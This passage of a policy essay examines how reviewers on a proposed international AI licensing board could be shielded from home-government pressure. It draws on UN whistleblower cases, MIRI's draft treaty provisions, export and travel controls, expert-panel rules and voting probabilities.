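The current definition of retaliation is also narrow, covering only harmful action that affects a person's "employment or working conditions". The 2005 policy covered any direct or indirect detrimental action, without mentioning employment. A tax inspection of the reviewer's father might have fitted that definition, but it would be hard to fit into the current one, even if a UN manager had arranged it.

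As an expert on mission, she may not be able to use the procedure. In January 2017 it covered staff, interns and UN volunteers. *Secretary-General Guterres approves updated UN whistleblower protection policy* (UN News, 2017) reported that a working group would consider doing more for consultants and individual contractors, and the UN Ethics Office's *Protection against retaliation* now includes both. It does not mention experts on mission. An expert with a consultant's contract could presumably qualify, but one whom a UN body had appointed without such a contract would struggle to. The January text says the UN may discipline staff who retaliate against outsiders dealing with it. This might deter a hostile colleague, but it doesn't entitle the expert to a review, interim measures or a remedy.

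The UN handles reprisals from outside the organization through a different channel. Every year the Secretary-General reports to the Human Rights Council on intimidation of people who cooperate with the UN on human rights, most recently in September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). A similar report on AI reviewers would embarrass State A, but it might not appear until a year after the vote.

### Wasserstrom, Reilly and Zambon

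In three well-known cases, officials relied on reporting rules of this kind, and the procedure gave none of them a remedy that was both quick and lasting.

James Wasserstrom, an American, ran the office that oversaw publicly owned companies for the UN mission in Kosovo. In 2007 he told UN investigators that he suspected senior officials of corruption over a planned power station. The mission closed his office and let his contract end. UN police stopped him at the border and searched his home, and guards put up his photograph to keep him out of UN buildings. The UN said that the mission had separate reasons for closing the office, and that the police were investigating a possible conflict of interest over consultancy work for Pristina's airport.

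The Ethics Office found a prima facie case of retaliation against Wasserstrom, but after an investigation concluded that nobody had retaliated. In 2012 a judge of the UN Dispute Tribunal, the lower of the UN's two staff courts, ruled for him, and in 2013 awarded him $65,000, far less than he had sought. The following year the Appeals Tribunal reversed the main ruling. A majority held that the Ethics Office only makes recommendations, which a staff court cannot review, and let him keep only the $15,000 awarded for costs.

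The 2017 bulletin wrote that limit into the rules. Staff may challenge how the administration acts on a recommendation, or its failure to act, but not the recommendation itself. Stoyanova considers this probably the most problematic part of the policy, because the General Assembly created the tribunals and a Secretary-General should not narrow their powers by bulletin. The Appeals Tribunal had already set the same limit, which weakens her objection. Either way, the limit hurts complainants, because after an unfavourable finding by the Ethics Office they can challenge only the original decision against them in court.

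Emma Reilly, a lawyer at the UN human rights office in Geneva, objected in 2013 when colleagues told Chinese diplomats whether particular activists would attend a Human Rights Council session. She argued that this endangered the activists and their relatives in China. The office said in 2017 that governments often asked such questions and that it confirmed names only once formal accreditation was under way, and only if it saw no obvious security risk. It later said it had stopped this practice in 2015. Reilly disputed that and took her concerns to diplomats and journalists. The UN dismissed her in November 2021 for unauthorised contacts with outsiders.

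Two years later, the UN Dispute Tribunal (2023) rejected one of her complaints, about the Ethics Office and an investigation, on the merits. It noted that a conflict of interest is an objective fact that does not depend on anyone's motive. The ruling did not settle whether giving China the names was safe, because staff courts judge decisions about a person's employment. A reviewer could face Reilly's problem if she thought the board's own managers were helping State A. She would be expected to report the managers' conduct to those same managers, and she could lose her post if she went to another government.

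Francesco Zambon's case comes closest to the State A example, because his work judged his own country. He was an Italian official at the World Health Organization's Venice office and led a study of Italy's response to the first wave of COVID-19. The WHO published it in May 2020 and withdrew it within a day. The study pointed out that Italy's pandemic plan dated from 2006. Zambon said that Ranieri Guerra, an Italian assistant director-general of the WHO, had pressed him to write that Italy had updated the plan in 2016, and had threatened his job. Guerra, who had earlier headed the prevention department at Italy's health ministry, denied making threats. The WHO said it had withdrawn the study because of factual errors and that the Italian government had not asked it to.

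Zambon reported the pressure internally at the WHO and resigned in March 2021, saying that the organization had isolated him. When prosecutors in Bergamo wanted to question him about Italy's response, the WHO invoked his immunity and told him not to go, but he went anyway. A reviewer's employer might likewise try to stop her from telling a court about pressure.

Guerra worked for the WHO, so its rules on misconduct applied to him. If he had still been at the ministry, the WHO would have had to handle Zambon's complaint as a diplomatic matter with Italy.

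### What Article X of MIRI's drafts would add

Article X of both MIRI drafts binds governments directly. Scher and colleagues explain that under the international system of nuclear inspections, an informant has no protection from his own government unless domestic law provides it, and they wanted to fill that gap.

The article protects anyone with material information, including public officials and researchers, who in good faith gives the agency or a member state credible evidence of a violation. It also protects family members and close associates who help or are at risk. States must prevent reprisals such as dismissal, threats, criminal charges, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. They must offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, provide travel documents and arrange secure transit. Non-disclosure agreements cannot block a protected report.

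A call from State A probably would not count as something to report. The article covers "actual, attempted, or planned violations" of the agreement and other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Its examples are hidden chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited training or research, evasion of verification and false declarations. Neither draft forbids governments from pressuring reviewers, so the call breaks no rule that she could cite. If the pressure works and the board grants the exemption, the run is no longer prohibited, which leaves her even less to report.

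She would have a better argument if she knew that the "medical" model was really a military one. The request would then contain a false declaration, and the call would be part of an attempt to get the request past the board. She could also argue that pushing a dangerous run through review poses a risk of extinction, but State A would reply that judging that risk is the board's job and that hers was only one of nine opinions. If the list of violations included attempts to influence reviewers, she would not need to make these arguments.

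Even if a report clearly qualified, protection would depend on the Executive Council, which decides whether a state has mistreated a whistleblower. In the If Anyone Builds It treaty, a majority of the Council can make that finding. Under the November agreement, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. If the Council finds a violation, it may order extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can include military strikes. These measures are meant for a secret superintelligence project. The Council seems unlikely to use them because a ministry held up a reviewer's passport, and none of them would give a dismissed reviewer her job back.

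### AI whistleblower laws in California and the EU

Laws that protect people who report dangerous AI would help her even less, because legislators wrote them for developers' workers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. As at the UN, once an employee shows that her report contributed to the action taken against her, the employer must justify that action by clear and convincing evidence.

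The act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. State A's run is 3×10^25 FLOP. A company that had never trained anything bigger would fall outside the act, so even the engineers behind the request could not rely on this part of it.

Scher and colleagues point to Recital 172 of the EU's AI Act, which extends the Union's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. Those protections come from a 2019 directive and cover a wide group, including civil servants, contractors, job applicants, former workers, and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. But the directive leaves the protection of classified information to national law, and a government that presses a reviewer on an international board has not obviously breached the AI Act.

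| Protection | Who could use it | Who must not retaliate | Relatives | Would it cover the call from State A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN policy | Staff, interns, volunteers, consultants and contractors | UN managers and staff | No | Yes as wrongdoing, but she may not qualify |
| Article X of MIRI's drafts | Anyone with material information | States, which must also stop others | Yes | Doubtful |
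| California's act | Certain employees of frontier developers | The developer | No | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | People who learn of a breach through work | Mainly employers | Only against harm connected with work | Probably not |

### If the reviewer from State A reports the call

The reviewer has her own account of the call, a record that it took place, and perhaps a note she wrote afterwards. Under the UN's standard, that should be enough for a protected report, because a first-hand account can support a reasonable belief, but it would not prove what the official said. State A would say that he was explaining the government's case, which he is allowed to do, and that she misunderstood him. Recording the call might be a crime in State A. She could at least create a document by sending him a polite message that describes his request and declines it, though he could reply that he never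 made the request. If every reviewer had to log such contacts, her note would look less like an accusation.

Confidentiality would do little to protect the reviewer. She is the only national of State A on the board, so the Director-General cannot protest without revealing to the official who called her that she reported it. If the Director-General stays silent to protect her, State A faces no consequences and may call her again.

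Under the November agreement, the report might also reach her government directly. Article X requires whistleblowers' identities to be protected and disclosed only when strictly necessary. But another paragraph requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives that is relevant to compliance, and forbids it to "filter or withhold" any. If State A is one of those two, it could demand to read the accusation against it. The drafters would need to say which paragraph prevails. The book treaty would be safer for her because it has no such rule on sharing information.

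She must also decide whether to report before the vote. If she does, her colleagues can judge State A's request knowing what it tried, but State A will say that her quarrel with its official has biased her and that she should withdraw. If she waits until afterwards and has voted no, she will seem to be making excuses for her vote. Reporting early is probably better, because a record that predates the vote makes it harder for State A to claim that later reprisals are a coincidence.

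Her husband and parents are still in State A. Article X would entitle them to asylum abroad, but they would first have to cross a border controlled by the government they were fleeing. The 1951 Refugee Convention's ordinary definition of a refugee covers only people already outside their country of nationality. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states might have to amend or supplement the convention to make AI whistleblowing a ground for protection. Their precedents include a 1949 American law that admitted up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. Both laws served American interests, and State A could use the comparison to call her a defector too.

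The family could leave quietly before she reports the pressure, but probably not in the few days before the vote. Her father may not want to go at all. He has done nothing wrong, and his pension, his friends and his doctor are in State A.

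## Would the protections hold for a strategically valuable training run?

The governments in the earlier cases wanted to control their staff, silence a critic or go on using a pesticide. State A may want a large training run, which can be worth far more to a state, especially if it happens soon. Whether the run is safe is a matter of judgement, so a slanted verdict is hard to prove. Reviewers would know code, data and weights (a model's trained parameters) that secrecy and export laws protect. Few people are qualified for the job, and many of them depend on AI companies or governments for a living. The governments most likely to press reviewers are also the ones the agreement can't work without. If all this is true, rules that often failed to protect translators and economists are unlikely to do better here.

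### What the run is worth to State A

Scher and colleagues think that whoever built an obedient superintelligence might gain economic, military or technological power that nobody could match. They also estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A state with a lead that short could lose it while a board deliberated. MIRI argues for a halt and has reason to stress the stakes, but a government could want a new model quickly without sharing all of MIRI's views.

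One run of 3×10^25 FLOP would be worth much less to State A than superintelligence. Models of that size already exist, and MIRI's drafts would let people keep using them, so State A would gain only the difference between the new model and the best one it already had. That difference could still be large. If training methods kept improving at the historical rate, a run of this size two years into the moratorium would match one nine times larger at the start, and State A's rivals could not legally train a model to match it. If the drafts' ban on research into better methods worked, the difference would be smaller, and State A would have less reason to pressure anyone.

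The drafters concede that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do, but the board would have to try to do so for every exemption. A reviewer who gave in to pressure from State A could therefore write a respectable opinion in favour of the run.

### What a reviewer would know

Under the November agreement, a state that plans a training run above 10^22 FLOP must hand over its training code and data, the finished model, and, on request, copies of the partly trained model. If exemptions came with the same conditions, the reviewer from State A and her colleagues would learn some of her country's most closely guarded secrets.

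Under the US "deemed exports" rule, an American company needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreigner, even in a conversation inside the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could use this and similar laws to enforce limits on AI research. If State A had such a rule, the reviewer might break it by discussing the file with the other eight members, who are all foreigners. Her immunity should cover what she said at a board meeting, but she would need the Director-General to assert it.

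A government can also suddenly change what its export controls cover. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the directive. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check their users' nationality.

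The department ended the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments.

The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the flaw minor. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent and fair process set out in statute. The order concerned finished models and did not involve an international board. Still, an order lasting 18 days would outlast the few days between the official's call to the reviewer and the vote.

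If State A issued a similar order covering the file on its own run, only one of the nine reviewers, its own citizen, could lawfully read it. Under MIRI's drafts, poor access to data is a reason to refuse a run, so State A might do better to give all nine a summary and let only her see the details than to hide everything. The other eight would have to rely on her account, so State A could win several votes by pressuring one person.

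### Who could do the job, and who lets them travel

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They added up the contributors named in announcements and papers for six models, a total of 2,708, and then allowed for companies that don't publish such lists. About 80% of the names come from three American companies and the rest from three Chinese ones.

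A reviewer doesn't have to be able to build a frontier model, so the shortage may be less severe than it looks from these numbers. When the UN advertised in 2025 for 40 experts to sit on a scientific panel on AI, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. But few of them are likely to have supervised a training run of 3×10^25 FLOP, and the board would sometimes need a member who had.

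China now requires people who do advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before they travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Nusca (2026) in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*. It already had similar controls on academics and executives of state-owned companies. According to Tom's Hardware, some AI engineers previously had to report their foreign trips but could still make them, and officials now choose whom to restrict by their importance to China's AI ambitions rather than just by employer or rank. A Chinese expert good enough to review large training runs would probably need approval too.

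In April, the Chinese government demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, and barred Manus's co-founders from leaving China. Investment rules in force since July restrict sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

Border rules that followed on 15 September allow the government to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that these bans have no fixed time limit. The authorities must normally notify the person in writing, but they may withhold the notice if it could affect national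 security, so a reviewer might not learn of her ban until she is at the airport.

China's internet regulator said the new rules were aimed at illegal activity and would not affect ordinary travellers. Beijing may also want to protect its experts. In 2025, officials warned AI leaders against visiting the United States, reportedly because the leaders might reveal important information or the Americans might detain them as leverage in negotiations (GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*).

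If China joined a moratorium, it would presumably let its reviewers attend meetings, since it would want their votes. But having to apply for permission before every trip would regularly remind reviewers that their government controls their travel.

MIRI's November agreement would give a government another way to pressure its own reviewer. Article IX requires each state to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to the forbidden areas. It also suggests that the United States and China interview people who used to do restricted research and monitor where they work, and it allows the researcher's home state to oversee the interviews. These measures are meant to catch secret projects, but they would also cover a reviewer who had once trained frontier models. An official from her home state could then have a lawful reason to sit in while she answered questions about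 her work.

A moratorium would also leave her fewer future jobs to choose from, because it would close most of the projects she might otherwise return to. Some of the best remaining jobs would be on runs that she and her colleagues had exempted.

### States the agreement could not lose

A moratorium could hardly survive without the United States or China, whereas the UN could have survived losing Poland if it had quarrelled more openly over Wesołowska. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if both countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years unless the two enforced the halt worldwide. In their draft, the members of the Executive Council also fund the regular budget, so the United States and China would at first pay all of it. Publicly accusing either country of pressuring a reviewer would risk the whole agreement, so a Director-General would be tempted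 to settle the matter quietly.

The American government has already objected to a much weaker body. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel, which only writes reports. The Inquirer reported that the American delegate said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Even if the government later changed its position enough to join a moratorium, it might still resent a board that ruled against it.

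However, State A would need the agreement too. It gives up training runs in exchange for its rivals giving up theirs, and its rivals would no longer be bound if the agreement collapsed.

### When pressing a reviewer pays

A simple sum can bring these considerations together. Pressing a reviewer pays if

gain × chance of changing the result > cost × chance of exposure.

The gain is what State A gets from an approval it would not otherwise have received. The loss is what it loses if others find out about the pressure, measured in the same units. All the numbers here are invented, but a 5% chance of changing the result is plausible. On a board of nine, if the other eight members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, the reviewer's vote is decisive about 27% of the time. If pressure has a one in five chance of changing that vote, it has about a 5% chance of changing the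 result.

| Case | Gain × chance of changing the result | Cost × chance of exposure | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | 100 × 5% = 5 | 100 × 30% = 30 | No |
| Prize ten times larger | 1,000 × 5% = 50 | 100 × 30% = 30 | Yes |
| Larger prize, exposure twice as likely | 1,000 × 5% = 50 | 100 × 60% = 60 | No |
| Larger prize, cost ten times higher | 1,000 × 5% = 50 | 1,000 × 30% = 300 | No |
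| Modest prize, quiet hint | 100 × 5% = 5 | 100 × 3% = 3 | Yes |

If State A has a 30% chance of being exposed and would lose 100 if it were, pressuring a reviewer becomes worthwhile once the gain exceeds 600. Above 2,000, it is worthwhile even if exposure is certain, so better detection would no longer deter State A. The board would have to make exposure more damaging or pressure less likely to work.

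A government may find it worthwhile to hint quietly to a reviewer about her second term even when it has little to gain, because so few people would ever hear of it. The larger gain from a strategically valuable training run matters mainly because it makes cruder methods worthwhile too, such as threatening her job or delaying her passport.

Whether AI is a harder case depends on how the penalty for pressuring a reviewer changes as the training run becomes more valuable. If State A's rivals also thought the run ten times as important, they might punish interference ten times as severely, and State A would again expect to lose more than it gained. The strongest reason to doubt this is that the rivals would need State A to stay in the agreement, and severe punishment might drive it out. The official who applies the pressure may also be acting on his own initiative in the hope of promotion, in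 which case he would bear little of the harm to his country.

### Rivals, reputation and measurement

State B would want to know whether State A had been phoning reviewers. Under the November agreement, the United States and China each use their intelligence services to do their own verification, so the chance that such calls would be exposed could be well above 30%. Either country could also veto an exemption, whatever the reviewers said. If State A expected a veto, it would have little reason to pressure the reviewers.

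But a spy agency that had intercepted the call might not want to reveal that it could listen to State A's telephones, and it might even use the recording to blackmail the reviewer. The veto protects the world from a corrupt approval by letting a government overrule the reviewers, but a board whose decisions the two largest powers can each cancel is close to being an advisory committee.

State A also has an interest in the board's reputation, because it will probably want approval for later runs and will want the board to be able to refuse State B. If everyone believed that State A had extorted its exemption, State B could use that as an excuse to begin its own run. This risk should restrain a government that expects to apply for exemptions every year, as governments did with methyl bromide. It would restrain State A much less if its leaders thought this one model would put them so far ahead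 that they would never need the board again. The deterrent also still depends on the chance of exposure, since the board's reputation would survive if nobody found out.

Relying on measurements could leave the reviewers less to decide. A second inspector can repeat a FLOP count, or check that the training code uses only methods on an approved list, as the November draft agreement requires for runs above 10^22 FLOP. A reviewer who miscounted in State A's favour would be easy to catch. But exemptions are for runs that have already failed the main test, and somebody also has to write the tests. Under the draft agreement, the technical body maintains the list of approved methods, and its Director-General can change the FLOP limits immediately for thirty days if waiting would create a security risk. The more the board relied on fixed rules, the more State A would gain by pressuring the people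 who write them.

Checks during the run may help more. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, so State A might pressure a reviewer into approving the run and still end up with only a partly trained model. To be sure of finishing the run, State A would have to influence the monitors as well as the reviewer.

### How the UN and EU AI panels try to stay independent

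The rules of the two best-known public panels of AI experts show how governments have approached independence in this field, though neither panel licenses training runs. The UN panel writes an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the report may not prescribe policy or cover military AI.

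Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the EU panel, which supports the Act's enforcement. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sought 60 experts. They are to warn the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, about models that may pose risks across the Union. They are also to advise on which models the Act should treat as posing such risks. Their warnings and advice do not bind the Commission.

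| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call; the General Assembly appoints them | The Commission, after an open call |
| Nationality | At most two members from any country | At least four-fifths from the EU and its close partners in the European Economic Area; normally one to three from each of those countries |
| Term | Three years | Two years, renewable |
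| Jobs at AI companies | Allowed, but members must disclose them | Forbidden |
| Funding | Voluntary donations, alongside existing UN resources | The Commission pays for travel and for certain tasks |
| Declarations of interest | Members make them to the UN | The Commission publishes them |

Governments disagreed about how independent of them the UN panel should be. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists them at Microsoft,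 Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The EU's rules would have excluded all four.

Some members also have close links to governments. The Japanese member chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under his country's Cabinet Office. The Russian member is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. At least ten members work mainly outside their own countries, several of them at American universities. Living abroad may weaken a home government's influence over an expert, but she may then need the host government's permission to stay.

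The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The panel's preliminary report drew criticism in July 2026. It named the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders, but did not give amounts or conditions, or include declarations of members' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they think readers should be able to check. They also found it unclear whether governments could filter the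 panel's findings, as they can at the IPCC, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The United Nations says its officials neither review nor approve the findings. But the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029, so governments could shut the panel down or change its rules if they disliked its work.

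Even if every member of the UN panel proves independent, we will learn little about how well a licensing board would resist government pressure. The panel's reports bind nobody, so a government gains little by getting a sentence softened, and pressing a member would seldom be worth the risk.

The EU's rules are stricter about AI developers, and they also apply to some governments. The European Commission (2025) requires experts to be independent of any "provider", which includes public authorities that develop AI. A scientist at a national laboratory that builds models might therefore be ineligible. Article 68 also forbids the experts to seek or take instructions from anyone. Because the Commission decides on renewals, a home government could not credibly offer one of its nationals a second term. However, the Commission can dismiss an expert it thinks no longer meets the independence requirements,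 which gives it considerable power over its advisers.

Applicants must also declare relevant circumstances involving their spouses, children and parents. The rule is meant to reveal conflicts of interest, such as a father's shares in an AI company, so few applicants would think to declare that their father lives in a country whose government might arrest him.

Another advantage of the EU panel, which no declaration could provide, is that few of its members would be judging their own country's most valuable projects. At most 12 of its 60 experts may come from outside the EU and its close partners, while the United States and China develop most of the frontier models. A global board could not easily achieve this, because Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to accept its authority unless it included their nationals.

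## What could be added to oaths and immunities?

Every reviewer on an AI board would have a home government, but the board's founders could reduce what that government can offer or threaten. Most of the possible measures have some precedent.

| Measure | Pressure it would block | Main cost or gap | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and pension from the board | Top-ups and threats to her salary | A bigger budget, which large states would mostly fund | European Court of Human Rights |
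| One long, non-renewable term | Hints about a second term | A weak reviewer stays for years | European Court of Human Rights |
| No secondment | Recall, or promotion by a ministry | Fewer qualified candidates | The UN's early rule that staff resign from other posts |
| A job or residence abroad afterwards | Offers and threats about a career at home | The new host may press her instead | American visas for former Soviet scientists |
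| Moving her family | Threats to relatives | Parents may refuse to go | Asylum for families in MIRI's drafts |
| Recusal from home-state requests | Most pressure to vote yes | The board loses her knowledge of State A | The panels that first examine seabed claims |
| Unsigned collective decisions | Rewards and reprisals for a known vote | Outsiders can't check for bias | Court of Justice of the European Union |
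| A register of government contacts | Private calls about a request | Intermediaries may escape it | American rules on private lobbying of regulators |
| Suspension of a request after proven pressure | Any pressure the board can prove | Rivals may invent accusations | Exclusion of bidders under EU procurement law |

### Pay, tenure and the job afterwards

If the board paid its reviewers a full salary, they could give up their university and ministry posts, and State A could no longer threaten their pay. Nine salaries of $300,000 would cost $2.7 million a year, less than 1% of the price of the chips for State A's run. Protecting the reviewers after the salary stops would be harder.

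The European Court of Human Rights was for years the only major international court without a pension plan for its judges. It has had one since 2009, but the rate is 1.75% of salary for each year of service, according to a 2014 report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. A judge who serves the full nine years earns a pension of about 16% of her salary, so she needs another job if she leaves at fifty.

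A reviewer's home government may control her next job. The Assembly's rapporteur, Boriss Cilevičs, found that of 30 retired judges, ten had become national judges or ombudspersons and eight had worked in their national administrations. Some former judges had trouble finding work, in extreme cases purportedly because their governments thought their rulings "insufficiently patriotic".

About a dozen European countries appear to let a judge suspend her old post and return to it later, and Cilevičs wanted more countries to do so. For an AI reviewer, this guarantee would have both benefits and drawbacks. If her old post is in one of State A's laboratories, the arrangement is close to a secondment, because State A decides how pleasant her return will be. The board could instead pay her for a few years after she leaves, or find her a post in another country. The new host country could threaten to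 withdraw her visa, so she should have several countries to choose from.

Limiting reviewers to a single term would remove State A's easiest threat, which is to block their reappointment. *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights* (Stiansen 2021) found that judges favoured their own states less after the court stopped reappointing them. However, *Shaping the Bench* cites a 2014 count in which 17 of 24 active international courts allowed reappointment.

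The single term also has to be long. The European court employs some junior lawyers on four-year contracts that it cannot renew, and Cilevičs thought their independence might be at risk in the last year, when they are looking for work and may need to please a state institution. If the board made the four-year term of the reviewer from State A non-renewable, she would spend a quarter of it in that position. But nine years is a long time in AI. A reviewer who took office in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, would have finished in 2026. Six or seven years might be a reasonable compromise, with technical staff to keep the reviewers up to date.

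Those staff need protection too, because whoever drafts the safety analysis may influence the result more than one of the nine voting members does. In 2014 the European court had 58 lawyers on loan from governments, in a registry with about 270 lawyers. Critics questioned their access to confidential files and influence over decisions. A board that needs engineers on loan from governments should at least keep them away from their own state's requests.

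### Protecting the family early

The European court's judges, their spouses and their minor children have diplomatic privileges, and the judges' immunity applies against their own states. Only the full court can waive that immunity. An AI board could adopt the same waiver rule, so that a Director-General hoping for State A's support could not single-handedly waive a reviewer's immunity.

Cilevičs also supported lifelong diplomatic immunity and passports for former judges and their families, because some had faced pressure after leaving office. Other experts thought this unnecessary. The proposal would not help the reviewer's father in State A, since neither it nor the existing rule clearly covers a judge's parents.

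The board could offer to move a reviewer's close relatives when it appoints her, years before any vote that might anger her government. The move would then look like an ordinary part of taking a job abroad, and State A would have less reason to stop the relatives at the border. Some parents would still refuse to move. The board could ask candidates about this in confidence, but it would have very few reviewers if it rejected everyone with relatives at home.

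### How well nine votes resist pressure

Suppose that all nine reviewers think State A's run is unsafe, and that State A presses every one of them. Each has a 0.2 chance of giving way, meaning that she votes yes against her own judgment. If each reviewer's decision is independent of the others', the chance that exactly *k* give way is

C(9, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(9−*k*),

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of nine. Adding the results for five, six, seven, eight and nine gives about 2%. The chance that at least one gives way is 1 − 0.8^9, or about 87%.

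A majority rule therefore resists pressure well when the reviewers agree, but a rule that lets one member decide alone is very vulnerable. If any member could veto a run, State B would need to sway only one reviewer to block a run that all nine considered safe, and it would succeed 87% of the time.

The 2% figure is the best case for majority rule because it applies only when nobody would honestly have voted yes. On a divided board, State A needs fewer people to give in to pressure.

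| Honest votes, no to yes | Who must give way | Chance that State A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 5 of 9 | 2% |
| 8 to 1 | 4 of 8 | 6% |
| 7 to 2 | 3 of 7 | 15% |
| 6 to 3 | 2 of 6 | 34% |
| 5 to 4 | 1 of 5 | 67% |

Honest reviewers will often disagree about a training run, so the lower rows matter more than the top one. The two-thirds rule in the If Anyone Builds It treaty would make it harder for a state to get a run approved by pressuring reviewers, but easier to block one. If a board of nine needed six votes to approve a run and five members honestly opposed it, State A would have to bend two of those five, and its chance of success would fall from 67% under a simple majority to 26%. If six members honestly supported a run, State B would need to bend only one of them to block it, and its chance of success would rise from 34% to 74%.

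The two-thirds rule still seems better for exemptions from a moratorium. State A can resubmit a run that the board wrongly refuses, but nobody can be sure of containing a dangerous model after a wrong approval.

### Reviewers who depend on the same people

All these figures assume that reviewers give in independently of one another. This would be false if several shared a nationality or an employer. Suppose State A funds the universities that employ five of the nine reviewers, and one threat to cut the grants moves either all five or none. If the threat has a 0.2 chance of working, a majority gives way 20% of the time instead of 2%. If three reviewers share an employer, the figure is about 7%.

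The link can also be looser. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a standard model in which each voter either follows a shared "opinion leader" or uses her own judgment. In its simplest version, where the leader is as likely as any voter to be right, the correlation between two votes is the square of the chance of following the leader. Karge studies whether voters find the right answer, but the same mathematics applies to pressure. Suppose the leader is a respected laboratory head who has a 0.2 chance of giving way to State A. If each reviewer follows the leader half the time, the correlation is 0.25, and a majority gives way about 15% of the time. Each reviewer individually still gives way only one time in five, so a background check on individuals would not reveal the problem.

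Adding reviewers might not fix this problem. Under the limit that Karge applies, enlarging the board in this example keeps making the majority safer only if each member's chance of following the leader stays below 37.5%. Above that, if State A captures the leader, it can expect to win over most of even a very large board. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) adds that groups with the same correlation between pairs of voters can differ greatly in how often the majority is right. A board should therefore look for the particular employers, funders and friendships that could move several votes together, and limit how many members share each one.

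### What recusal changes

Recusal here means that a reviewer takes no part in any request from her own state. If the three linked reviewers in the earlier example were nationals of State A and stepped aside, State A would need five of the remaining six to give way. The chance would fall from 7% to about 0.2%, provided the board still required five votes.

Keeping that requirement makes approval harder. If each reviewer is equally likely to vote yes or no, a request succeeds 50% of the time with nine reviewers but only 36% with eight. The board would need a substitute to avoid this. At the European Court of Human Rights, each state submits a list of three to five possible substitutes in advance, and the court's president picks one when the national judge can't sit. This stops a government from choosing a substitute to suit a particular case. An AI board could do better by drawing a substitute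 by lot from citizens of uninvolved countries.

National judges at the European court normally hear cases involving their own country, and they bring knowledge of its law and language. The reviewer from State A also has useful knowledge, but she could share it by answering her colleagues' technical questions in a recorded session, then leave before they discuss their decision.

For the reviewer in the example, recusal would probably help more than any other measure. The official would have no reason to ask for her vote on State A's run, and State A would have no vote to punish her for. But he could still press her to refuse State B's next request. If reviewers also had to step aside from requests by their governments' main rivals, a board with several American and Chinese members might have too few people left to judge the most important runs. State A could also put pressure on foreign reviewers,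 though most governments have less power over them.

### Secret votes and the judicial trilemma

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that an international court can't be fully independent, accountable and transparent at the same time. Judges are independent if they can decide cases without fear of punishment, and accountable if states have some control over them, mainly through reappointment. The court is transparent if outsiders can see how each judge voted. A government that knows a judge's vote and controls her next term can punish her for it, so a court that is both transparent and accountable loses independence.

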